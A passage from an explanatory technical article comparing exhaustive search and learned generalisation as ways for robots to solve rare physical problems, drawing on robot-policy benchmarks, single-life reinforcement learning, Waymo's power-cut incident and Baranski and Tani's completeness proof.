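# Search and learned generalisation as ways for artificial agents to solve rare physical problems

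## What counts as a one-off problem, and two ways to solve it

An agent, whether an animal or a robot, sometimes meets a physical problem that it has never met before and may never meet again. It has little or no experience of such a one-off problem to learn from, and has to deal with it on that occasion. Robotics and artificial intelligence offer two broad ways to do this. When the problem arises, the agent can search for a behaviour that works. Alternatively, it can rely on learned generalisation, in which a system that engineers have fitted to earlier cases also succeeds on new ones.

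Baranski and Tani (2024) argue for search in *Life, uh, Finds a Way* with the example of a city dweller, who mostly walks on flat ground and occasionally steps round a puddle or a pothole. In wild country with brambles, gorges and boulders, the same person would have to climb, crawl and slide instead of walking normally. Baranski and Tani claim that inexperience would slow the person but not stop them, because they could search for something that works, whether or not they generalised well. *Life, uh, Finds a Way* argues that generalisation needs extensive experience and can be unreliable when a problem is wholly new.

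The example illustrates the claim better than it supports it. An adult from the city has spent decades balancing, gripping and climbing stairs, and Baranski and Tani themselves allow that someone who can draw on memories of a jungle gym would get through faster. How much of the work the search does, and how much the old experience does, remains open. (Some people who wander into gorges also do not get out.)

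### The basic terms

Suppose a wheeled robot carries supplies along the same hospital corridor every day. One morning a large roll of carpet blocks the way, and the robot has never seen one before.

The *state space* is the set of all situations that the robot and its surroundings can be in. A list of numbers describes each situation, and here it gives the robot's position, heading and speed, and the roll's position and angle. Baranski and Tani define a problem as a gap between the agent's current state and the state it wants to be in. They give their agent direct, noise-free access to the whole list, whereas a real robot has to estimate it from cameras and other sensors.

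A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the agent observes directly to an action. The hospital robot's policy turns camera images into wheel speeds many times a second. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) define a policy that also takes an instruction in words. Baranski and Tani argue that an agent should be able to try something totally different after a failure, and that this is hard to arrange with a policy network because the agent's behaviours exist only implicitly, in the network's weights.

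A *low-level controller* is a much simpler mechanism that tries to move the agent to a nearby target state and reports success or failure. The robot's controller might drive towards a point half a metre ahead and report failure if the wheels turn for five seconds without progress. A *plan* is a sequence of intermediate targets, or waypoints, for the controller. For example, a plan might send the robot to the end of the roll, through the gap by the wall, and back to the middle of the corridor. If the controller misses one waypoint, the whole plan fails. Baranski and Tani build in targets because a search must detect failures to choose what to try next, and a movement can fail only if it has a target. The word *behaviour* covers both the plan and the movement it produces.

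In a laboratory, someone usually puts the agent back at the start after a failed attempt, which is called a *reset*. The hospital robot gets no resets, so if it wedges itself under the carpet, it has to carry on from there. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) defined a research problem with this condition, called single-life reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). Their example is a rescue robot that must fetch an object from a fallen building, knowing only what the building was like before it fell. The robot has to succeed once, rather than learn a policy that can do the job repeatedly. Its single trial may last tens of thousands of time steps, so it can make many attempts, but it cannot start afresh. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which would not be true of a robot near an open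 stairwell.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022), by Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images and then used at night. Rarity is a separate problem. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when conditions have not changed, because its finite training set held too few of them. The carpet could be an example of either. The hospital may have begun a renovation that will leave corridors looking like this for months, or something similar may always have turned up every few years.

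Finally, *sample efficiency* is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of success. For one-off problems, it also matters when the agent gets that experience. Suppose one robot gets past the carpet on its first try after a million practice runs, and an untrained robot does so on its fortieth try. The untrained robot used far less experience in total, but the ward had to wait through 39 failed tries, so the two robots are hard to rank on a single scale.

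### Solving a problem at all, and solving it fast

Discussions of adaptability often merge the question of whether an agent will eventually solve a problem with the question of how long it will take. Baranski and Tani separate them with the term hyperadaptability, the capacity to solve every physically solvable problem in finite time. On their account, knowledge and quick inference make a hyperadaptable agent faster but are not necessary for hyperadaptability.

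An agent can have either property without the other. A robot that takes nine days to find its way past the carpet has solved the problem in the first sense, but is of no use to the ward. A policy that deals with most new obstacles immediately is fast, but may not solve the rest at all. This creates some tension in Baranski and Tani's case for search. They motivate it by observing that a real problem often has to be solved now, yet success in finite time can take arbitrarily long. If the search is quick enough, that has to be because of the order in which it tries things.

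*The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) defines a MacGyver problem, named after the improvising television hero, as one whose goal the agent could reach, but not with only the states and actions it currently knows about. An example is a robot that has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver and does not know that a coin would work. The paper proves that if the number of states is finite, a brute-force search can always determine whether a problem is of this type. It also proves that this question is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest questions answerable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. The search therefore always finishes in principle, but in the worst case it would need more time and memory than any agent has.

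### Searching by acting and searching in a model

The hospital robot could look for a solution by trying actions in the corridor. It pushes the middle of the roll, then one end, then tries the gap by the wall. This is *search by acting*. Each physical trial takes time, uses battery charge and carries some risk of damage. It may also change the problem, since a bad shove can jam the roll against a door frame. The robot can also only test what it can reach from where it stands.

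*Search in a model* means predicting the results of candidate behaviours before carrying one out. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example using CartPole, a standard test task in which a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, compares the predicted states and takes the better push. Checking a candidate takes so little computation that the agent may be able to check thousands, provided that the model is right about whatever decides the outcome. In the corridor, that is perhaps the weight of the carpet and whether it rolls.

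Baranski and Tani use the same distinction to set their method apart from two well-known families of motion planner. Those planners rely on a description of the free space that they can consult at any time, whereas Baranski and Tani's agent finds out whether a move is possible only by attempting it. They concede that inefficient exploration therefore wastes many attempts.

The model an agent searches in is either built by an engineer or learned from earlier data. Search in a learned model also depends on experience carrying over to the new case, so search and learned generalisation overlap. However, experience of how things move when pushed may well transfer even when a policy's experience of what to do does not.

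### New under which description?

Whether a robot faces a one-off problem depends on how one describes the problem, and nothing in the problem determines which description to use. For example, a door might jam because the frame has swollen and a mop has fallen behind it. That exact scene is probably unique, but it is also a familiar case of pushing something that resists.

Boult and colleagues formalise this dependence. To call a situation novel, one needs a measure of dissimilarity suited to the task, a threshold, and a record of what the agent has experienced. Different choices give different theories of novelty, infinitely many for any one task. Their CartPole tests show why the task matters. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole within reasonable limits, an agent tuned to the old values kept the pole up just as well. The world was therefore new in its physical constants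 but not in what it required the agent to do.

If novelty is relative to an agent's past experience, two agents face the same novelty only when their pasts are identical. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) notes this and instead defines novelty by changes in the environment, so that agents can be compared.

For robots that handle objects, Gao and colleagues offer a practical way to separate these descriptions. They start from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and ask whether a change affects the images the robot receives, the wording of the instruction, or the movements an expert would make. One change can affect several of these. A different table surface makes the problem look new, but the right movement stays the same. A heavier carrot that looks the same requires a different movement. Problems that look familiar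 but need a new behaviour are probably more treacherous, since the robot can't tell from the image that anything has changed.

The dispute between search and learned generalisation is therefore partly about how finely to describe problems. If they are described in fine detail, each one is unprecedented and no training data can exist for it. But many of the same problems can also be described as pushing, lifting or going round something, and training data for these is plentiful. A useful description groups problems that the same behaviour solves, but an agent needs this grouping before it has solved the new problem.

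Search has the same difficulty, because it too works within a description. In another of Sarathy and Scheutz's examples, a robot must move a block without touching it. The solution is to cover the block with a towel and push the covered block, but the robot's description doesn't include one object covering another or an action for pushing. The robot can't find the solution by searching through its existing actions, however long it searches, until it extends its description.

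### Many kinds of problem, each met rarely

Baranski and Tani assume that one-off problems are common enough to matter, because problems come from a fat-tailed distribution in which a few kinds turn up constantly, very many kinds turn up once or a few times, and the rare kinds together make up a substantial share. They conclude that learning a general policy is irrelevant or impossible in such a setting, and that only solving the current problem quickly matters.

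One source they cite for the assumption is *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Chan, Lampinen and colleagues. It describes an agent that practised with 50 objects in a simulated room, where some objects appeared very often and others hardly ever. The agent looked almost perfect when tested on objects in the same proportions, but it behaved correctly less than 60% of the time on the ten rarest. The agent is now old, but an average can hide failures on rare cases in newer agents too. However, Chan and colleagues built the skew into their environments, and their evidence that the real world is skewed concerns such things as word frequencies and the objects that infants see. It is plausible that whole physical problems follow the same pattern, but this remains an assumption.

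With a log of past problems one can estimate how much of the tail is still unseen. The tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which bears the names of the statistician I. J. Good and of Alan Turing. In the form that Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, it reads

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases logged).

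Suppose the hospital robot has logged 10,000 problems, and 1,200 of them are of a kind that occurs only once in the log. The chance that the next problem is of a kind not yet in the log is then about 1,200/10,000, or 12%. To see why, imagine that an entry picked at random had come last. It would have been a new kind of problem only if no other entry was of the same kind, which is true of 1,200 of the 10,000 entries.

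For a log of this size, the estimate is quite precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of cases, which here means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. Vipulanandan and colleagues stress that the estimate is much less precise for small logs. With 15 cases, three singletons give an estimate of 20%, while two give 13%. The calculation also assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and a renovation that fills the corridors with carpet, ladders and dust sheets violates both conditions.

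The estimate also depends on the level of description, because somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. If every colour and angle of carpet is a separate kind, nearly all entries in the log become singletons and the estimate approaches 100%. If entries are recorded only as "obstacle, movable", it may fall below 1%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, observed this effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and then adding the intensity of the movement raised it to 78. The share of cases in states with too few examples rose with each refinement, though the recordings were the same. With a still finer division of a second data set, about 95% of cases fell in states with fewer than five examples.

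The number of rare kinds of problem therefore depends partly on how finely one sorts them, and the 12% in the invented log does not predict how often the robot will fail. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case in road traffic need not be difficult, even if nobody saw it during development. Similarly, the robot will solve some of its unseen problems with the same push it has used a thousand times.

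## Learned generalisation: how experience carries over, and where it fails

A push that the hospital robot has already learned will sometimes work on a new obstacle. Whether it works depends largely on how engineers trained the robot's policy. In imitation learning, they record an expert doing a task, often a person steering the robot by remote control, and adjust the policy's network until its actions match the expert's. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the network to make actions that earn high rewards more likely.

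### Training for the average

Both methods optimise an average over past cases. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trains its policies mainly by imitation. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, state the goal of training for one of them, in slightly simplified notation, as

maximise, over the weights θ, the average of log π_θ(a | o, C) across the training data.

Here o stands for what the robot observed, C for the instruction and other context, and a for the actions in the recording. The network assigns those actions the probability π_θ(a | o, C). Reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward, which is also an average, taken over the situations in which the agent practises.

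If the data contain several kinds of case, the average error is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …,

where p is a kind's share of the data and e is the policy's error rate on it. Suppose that rolls of carpet make up one case in 10,000 and that the policy gets every one of them wrong. Curing this completely would lower the average error by 0.0001. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1.98% on a kind that makes up half the data would lower it by just as much.

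A large network can often do both, so a small weight doesn't necessarily lead to a poor result. The shortage of examples is probably harder to overcome, because a recorded example with one carpet doesn't show what to do with a heavier one. Engineers can give rare cases more weight in training, but only the ones they have. A kind of problem that is absent from the data has p = 0, and if the distribution of problems is as fat-tailed as Baranski and Tani assume, some kinds will always be absent.

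### How small errors compound

A robot's actions also determine what it sees next, so a policy that is accurate on the recorded cases may soon find itself outside them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. A task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The policy differs from the expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Then

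total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε.

Informally, the policy has a chance ε of making a mistake at each of the T steps. The expert never made that mistake, so the data contain no examples of the state that follows it. In the worst case, the policy then errs at every remaining step, so one mistake can lead to as many as T errors. With T chances of a first mistake, each with probability ε, the expected number of errors is at most T²ε.

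With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows a policy that is 99% accurate to be wrong at every step. This is too pessimistic, since the policy gets through all 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it makes about 37 mistakes on average. In a prediction problem that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, the figure is about 29. Both are far more than the single mistake one might expect from a 1% error rate, and for small ε the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

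Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy controls the robot, and an expert labels each state the robot reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. The error rate ε is now measured on the states that the policy itself visits, and the extra loss is roughly uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

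If we count only disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the example gives about one mistake in 100 steps. When a mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. In the corridor, brushing against the wall delays the robot by a few steps, but jamming the roll in a door frame could stop it from finishing the task.

DAgger needs an expert to label states during training, and nobody will have labelled the states that follow a failed push at a carpet the robot has never seen. Broader data give some protection. The training data for π0.7 include failed runs by earlier models and runs in which a person corrected the robot, so they cover some of the states that mistakes lead to. The policy also predicts 50 actions at once and carries out 15 or 25 of them before predicting again, which may help because it makes fewer separate decisions.

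### New problems as recombinations of old ones

The best case for learned generalisation is a problem that is new as a whole but consists of familiar parts. If the training data are broad enough, the policy may only have to combine them. Ai and colleagues tested this with π0.7, a vision-language-action model. Such a model starts as a network trained on images and text, then learns from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind also builds models of this type, most recently the one Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

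π0.7 is trained on data from many different robots, videos of people and the web. Some of the demonstrations are clumsy, and Ai and colleagues argue that a network trained naively on such a mixture would average over good and bad ways of doing a task. They therefore label the robot recordings with speed, quality and mistakes, and at run time they prompt the model for high quality and no mistakes. The prompt can also include generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

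In their most striking test, π0.7 had to fold a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Its folding data came mostly from smaller, lighter robots and none of it from these arms. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded in 80.6%. With only 30 attempts, the human success rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and Ai and colleagues do not state in the text how many attempts the robot made. The policy's change of technique is still impressive. Operators of the small robots usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

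The policy also did some short new tasks without further training, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues then retrained it without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks. The retrained policy did much worse on new tasks than a version trained without a random fifth of the data. This is fairly direct evidence that variety in the data matters, not just quantity.

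They report success rates of 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, compared with often more than 90% on familiar tasks. A 70% success rate would be remarkable for a robot that can try again, but much less reassuring for one that has only one attempt.

The robot did not complete longer new tasks from a single instruction. A person had to talk it through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, with commands such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues could later train a second policy on these commands to replace the person, but by then the task was no longer new.

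It is also hard to tell how new the tasks were. Ai and colleagues collected no robot data for the air fryer task, but similar appliances appear in their human videos and in outside data sets. They concede that the data may contain related skills under other labels, but argue that recombining such skills is essentially what this kind of generalisation is. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful robot. But it means that the 60 to 80% figure comes from problems whose parts were probably in the data, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when a part is missing.

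The robotics company Generalist describes its own results in a similar way. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5 model, after learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, did the job with a banana when researchers swapped it for the brush. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The model can also attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

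Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies upload data from their own application and fine-tune a model before they use it, so customers do not yet rely on recombination alone.

### General AI models at the controls

The highest success rates on unseen tasks in 2026 came from systems without special training in robot control. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model from Anthropic, directly to a robot arm. The model looks at camera images, writes and runs code, moves the gripper, and looks again before its next move. It had no demonstrations of the tasks, and the surrounding software supplies no ready-made grasping or pushing skills.

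On 12 real tasks with nine trials each, the general model succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. FLUX 3 Action, a policy that predicts future images as it acts, succeeded in 49, and π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, in 30. All three put a cube and a banana in a bowl every time. When the task was to cover each cube with a cup and then uncover the yellow one, the general model succeeded in all nine trials and the other two failed all nine. The procedure gave the general model one advantage, because it could clear an error in the arm's controller and carry on, whereas such an error ended the trial for the other two. The general model was also slower, averaging 280 seconds per successful trial, three quarters of it spent reasoning, against 44 seconds for FLUX.

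Some of what the system did looks more like search by acting than like a policy. When a book lay flat and the gripper could not grasp it, the system pushed the book to the edge of the table first. When something blocked the arm, it inferred a shelf that it could not see and changed its approach. However, the quality of these attempts depends heavily on what the model has learned. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the same software succeeded in 82.8% of trials with Opus 5.5 but only 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5. The result is good news for broad learning, but less so for policies that map images straight to actions. (None of these comparisons includes π0.7.)

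OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a similar result on ten RoboLab tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 49 successes in 50 trials, against 18 for π0.5. It did much worse on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, where *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports an average of 22.48%, about three points above the best public robot policy. The model succeeded in 60% of trials on a pushing task where no public policy exceeded 1%, but failed every trial on a task where one policy reached 90%. Without practice, Apple's system also reached only 26.4% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. A success rate near 100% on one set of unseen tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict success on another.

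### What happens when one thing changes

Tests that change one factor at a time show more precisely where learned behaviour fails. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many policies succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies, varying seven factors separately. The table gives the mean drop in success rate across the ten policies, and the success rates of two of them.

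| Factor | What changed | Mean loss (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% before) | π0 (94.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, position and angle of the outside camera | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | Joint angles of the arm | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Sensor noise | Blur and distortion in the images | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new place | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
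| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Instruction | Wording | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | Textures of walls and surfaces | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

The two largest losses follow changes that affect how the arm has to move or how the image relates to that movement, while a new wall texture affects neither. The layout tests fit this explanation, since adding objects did little harm to several of the policies but moving the target did much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised positions.

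The small loss from rewording the instruction is misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to carry on with the original task.

One-off problems seldom differ from training in just one factor. When Fei and colleagues combined two changes, the policy OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the effects of each change alone would predict. They also trained a version of this policy on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a changed camera, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

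Newer models have improved on some of these figures. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success under changed starting poses and 87.8% overall for a model trained only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. In the same comparison, π0.5 reached 85.7% overall. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult, and one model evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026) still fell from about 97% success in standard trials (1,935 of 2,000) to 80% on the LIBERO-Plus variants (8,027 of 10,030). Even so, much of the fragility that Fei and colleagues measured evidently came from the models of the time rather than from learning itself.

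A policy that copes well with a scene that looks different can still fail when the scene requires a different behaviour. LIBERO-PRO, a separate benchmark, swaps the positions of objects and alters what the robot has to do. On the part of the benchmark that Bagherieh and colleagues used, π0.5 succeeded in 34.9% of trials, whereas their own system reached 95.2% when they paired it with Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

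Learned skills can also carry over very poorly to a new setting. *MESA* (2026) describes a test of three Physical Intelligence policies, trained on real robots, in a new simulator without further training. They completed between 0.23% and 1.77% of the intermediate steps. The test shows how far performance can fall when the conditions of training and use differ in several ways whose effects nobody has separated. It does not show how the policies would do in a real kitchen, since simulated images differ from real ones in many ways at once.

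### One life, no resets

These benchmarks start each trial afresh. In single-life reinforcement learning, a problem Chen and colleagues defined in 2022, the agent gets no fresh start. Their experiments use an earlier generation of methods, but they explain well why a learned policy has trouble recovering once it is in an unfamiliar situation.

Chen and colleagues used four simulated domains. In each, the agent had data from a related environment and then a single trial of at most 200,000 steps in a changed one:

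- An agent that had learned to move a mug to a coaster found the mug in a new place.
- A point that had to cross a plane met a strong sideways wind.
- A two-legged running robot met hurdles.
- A kitchen robot had to close both a microwave and a cabinet, having only ever closed one or the other.

Plain imitation failed in all four. The natural alternative is fine-tuning, in which the agent keeps learning by reinforcement during its one trial. It starts with an estimate, learned in the old environment, of how much reward it can expect from each state. This estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, and where it is too high, it can lead the agent further from the states it knows. In ordinary training a reset would stop this, but the single trial has no reset and the reward may come only at the very end, so the agent can drift indefinitely.

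Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE (Q-weighted adversarial learning), rewards the agent for returning to states like those in its earlier data. During the trial, a second network learns to tell states in the earlier data from states in the current trial. If this network assigns a state probability q of belonging to the earlier data, the agent receives an extra reward of −log(1 − q), which rises from about 0.1 at q = 0.1 to 2.3 at q = 0.9.

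Some familiar states are more useful than others, so QWALE weights each earlier state by exp(Q − b) when it trains the second network. Q is the reward that the agent expected from that state onwards in the old environment, and b is the corresponding value for the agent's present state. This weighting draws the agent towards familiar states that are closer to the goal than its present one.

In ten runs on each of four domains, QWALE completed 35 of 40 trials and fine-tuning completed 19. In the wind domain, QWALE completed eight of ten and fine-tuning completed one. Chen and colleagues report that QWALE improved success by 20 to 60% over the alternatives. Fine-tuning with a bonus for visiting new states completed only 15 of the 40 trials, so exploring more did not help by itself.

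QWALE's average times ranged from 44,000 to 80,000 steps, or roughly 40 minutes to over an hour at 20 steps a second. That is acceptable for clearing a corridor but not for catching a falling tray. The method also assumes that the route to the goal passes through familiar states, which was true in these four domains, where the task stayed the same. If the solution requires going somewhere the agent has never been, favouring familiar states may even hinder it.

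More recent systems adapt in other ways when deployed. *WAM-TTT* (2026) describes a robot model that adapts to a task by adjusting a small part of its network to predict a few videos of people doing it. Across nine tasks in unfamiliar homes, with 25 trials each, the adapted model completed an average of 46.2% of the work, compared with 32.5% for the same model without the videos and 14.8% for π0.5.

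Bagherieh and colleagues leave the network unchanged and let their system keep notes on what worked and what failed. With practice on each RoboDojo task, its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. Attempting each of the 42 tasks just once raised the rate to 57.6%, and the gains extended to tasks the system had not yet attempted. This second test is closer to what an agent faces when it meets many problems once each, and the result suggests that experience with one such problem can help the agent with others.

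### Asking a human

In some of these examples, a person supplied the missing knowledge by talking the robot through the air fryer task or by appearing in a video. Asking for help is a third option besides searching and relying on experience. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, routinely uses this option, and a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can go wrong.

A power cut in San Francisco affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several of them standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

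According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone has to stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is making the safest choice. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo told its cars to pull over and temporarily suspended the service. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively.

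This is the company's own account, and it omits how many cars stopped. If it is right, the system could easily handle a single dark signal, and the rare event was a large number of them at once. Human operators can keep up when cars need help at different moments. In an invented example, ten operators can each answer two requests a minute. They can easily handle 300 requests spread over a day. If the same 300 arrive within five minutes, 200 are still waiting after those five minutes, and the last car gets its answer ten minutes later.

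The event that creates the need for help can also cut off access to it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. An operator may then have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

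An agent that asks for help also needs somewhere safe to wait. The hospital robot can stand beside the carpet until a porter comes, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction obstructs other road users.

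## A complete search over behaviours: the guarantee and its cost

A robot with no suitable training and nobody to ask can still try things. In October 2024, Baranski and Tani posted a theory (revised in July 2025) of how an agent could do this so thoroughly that it would always find a solution if one exists. This is called a complete search, and its guarantee holds however little the agent knows. But the search can take an enormous number of trials, and the guarantee fails if a trial does damage that the agent cannot undo.

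### Plans with room for error

Baranski and Tani's theory requires the low-level controller to end every attempt after a finite time, whether or not it reaches its target. From any state, the controller can reach only some targets. A plan (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) takes the agent further by chaining moves together.

Suppose the hospital robot is 60 cm wide and has to pass through a 70 cm gap between the roll of carpet and the wall. Any waypoint within 5 cm of the middle of the gap works. If the gap were exactly 60 cm wide, a waypoint in the exact middle would still work in theory, but the slightest error would stop the robot. Baranski and Tani call a plan *robust* if, for some distance ε greater than zero, every plan whose waypoints lie within ε of the original ones also succeeds. They ignore all other plans because no real agent has infinitely precise control.

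Two robust plans are equivalent if they start in the same state and end in the same state, so the agent needs only one plan from each class. Driving through the gap in one sweep is equivalent to doing it in three short moves. (Pushing the roll aside is not, because it leaves the roll somewhere else and so ends in a different state, though the ward would hardly care.)

Formally, an agent is hyperadaptable if, for every pair of states s and s′ in the region its robust plans can reach, it can generate a robust plan from s to s′ within some finite time t.

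The guarantee covers only problems that some chain of the given controller's moves can solve, which is narrower than "every physically solvable problem" suggests. If the controller can drive but not lift, a problem that requires lifting a carpet counts as unsolvable, even if the robot has a working arm.

Baranski and Tani add that an agent can be hyperadaptable only if it can search exhaustively, since otherwise it might miss a behaviour it needs. The definition does not imply this, because an agent with a correct map of the building and a good route planner could generate every plan it needs without searching through the others. The case for exhaustive search is strongest when the agent has no knowledge it can trust.

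### Turning an endless choice into a list

To search exhaustively, the agent has to work through the candidates in some order. It cannot do this with all plans, because even a single waypoint on a line from 0 to 1 can lie at any real number in that range. The real numbers are *uncountable*, so any list of them, even an infinite one, leaves some out. But fractions are countable. The agent can list them by denominator (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on) and reach each one after finitely many others. There is also a fraction as close as one likes to any point on the line.

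Baranski and Tani build a similar list of waypoints. The agent starts with a few, each at the centre of a ball-shaped region of the state space, and then changes this set of regions with two operations. *Refinement* replaces a region with several smaller ones that together cover it, which gives the agent finer control there. *Extension* adds larger regions around an existing one, so the agent can try waypoints in places it had not considered.

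The search needs both operations. In Baranski and Tani's example, the city dweller comes to a steep cliff with foliage on either side. Someone who only refined could spend forever on slightly different ways of climbing the cliff and never check for a gentler slope past the foliage. With only extension, they would consider ever more distant places, but their waypoints would be too coarse for a narrow gap. The sequence of operations must therefore be *balanced*, so that the agent eventually extends every region and later refines it.

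At each stage, the agent has finitely many waypoints, and so finitely many plans that use no waypoint twice. Excluding plans that repeat a waypoint loses nothing, because returning to an earlier state only adds a loop. In principle, the agent can therefore try every remaining plan at one stage before moving on to the next.

### Why some stage contains a plan that works

Suppose that a robust plan leads from the agent's present state to the goal, with a tolerance of ε. The agent knows neither the plan nor ε. It will still find a plan that works, for the following reasons:

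1. Each extension adds regions larger than the one they surround, so the area they cover grows without limit. Sooner or later, every waypoint of the unknown plan lies inside some region.
2. Refinement leaves no holes. Once a waypoint lies inside a region of a certain size, it will always lie inside a region at least that small.
3. The agent eventually refines every region, so the smallest region around each waypoint shrinks until its radius is below ε. The plan has only finitely many waypoints, so at some finite stage this is true of all of them.
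4. The centres of these small regions lie within ε of the unknown plan's waypoints. By the definition of robustness, the plan through the centres also succeeds, and the agent will try it.

In the corridor, the tolerance is 5 cm. If the first region is a disc with a radius of 1 m and each refinement halves the radius, five refinements reduce it to about 3 cm. The middle of the gap then lies within that distance of some waypoint, but covering the original disc takes at least 1,024 discs of this size.

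Baranski and Tani do not spell out all of these steps. In the 2024 version, they offered the central claim as a conjecture. In the 2025 version, they state as part of a definition that the waypoints of a balanced sequence come arbitrarily close to every reachable state. But the missing argument is elementary, and this part of the theory is sound given its assumptions.

### The assumptions

There are quite a few of these, and Baranski and Tani acknowledge most of them as limitations:

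- The agent knows its own state exactly, and ordinary (Euclidean) distance measures how alike two states are. Even a compass heading causes trouble here, since 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers.
- There is no noise, and the world is deterministic, so the same attempt from the same state always ends in the same way. One failure is then enough to rule a plan out. If a good push worked only half the time, an agent that crossed off each failure would lose the good push half the time too.
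- Somebody has supplied a controller whose moves are good enough to solve the problem when chained together. The theory has no means of improving it.
- There is no state that the agent can enter but never leave, and none that it can leave but never return to.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory, because the number of regions keeps growing. Baranski and Tani's algorithm, ARMS, deletes regions when it reaches a fixed limit, so the proof does not strictly apply to the program they tested.

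### Each attempt starts where the last one ended

The last step of the proof, where the agent tries the plan, is harder to justify than the rest. The plan starts from the agent's initial state, but without resets, a failed attempt leaves the agent in a different state, and it then needs a plan that starts from there.

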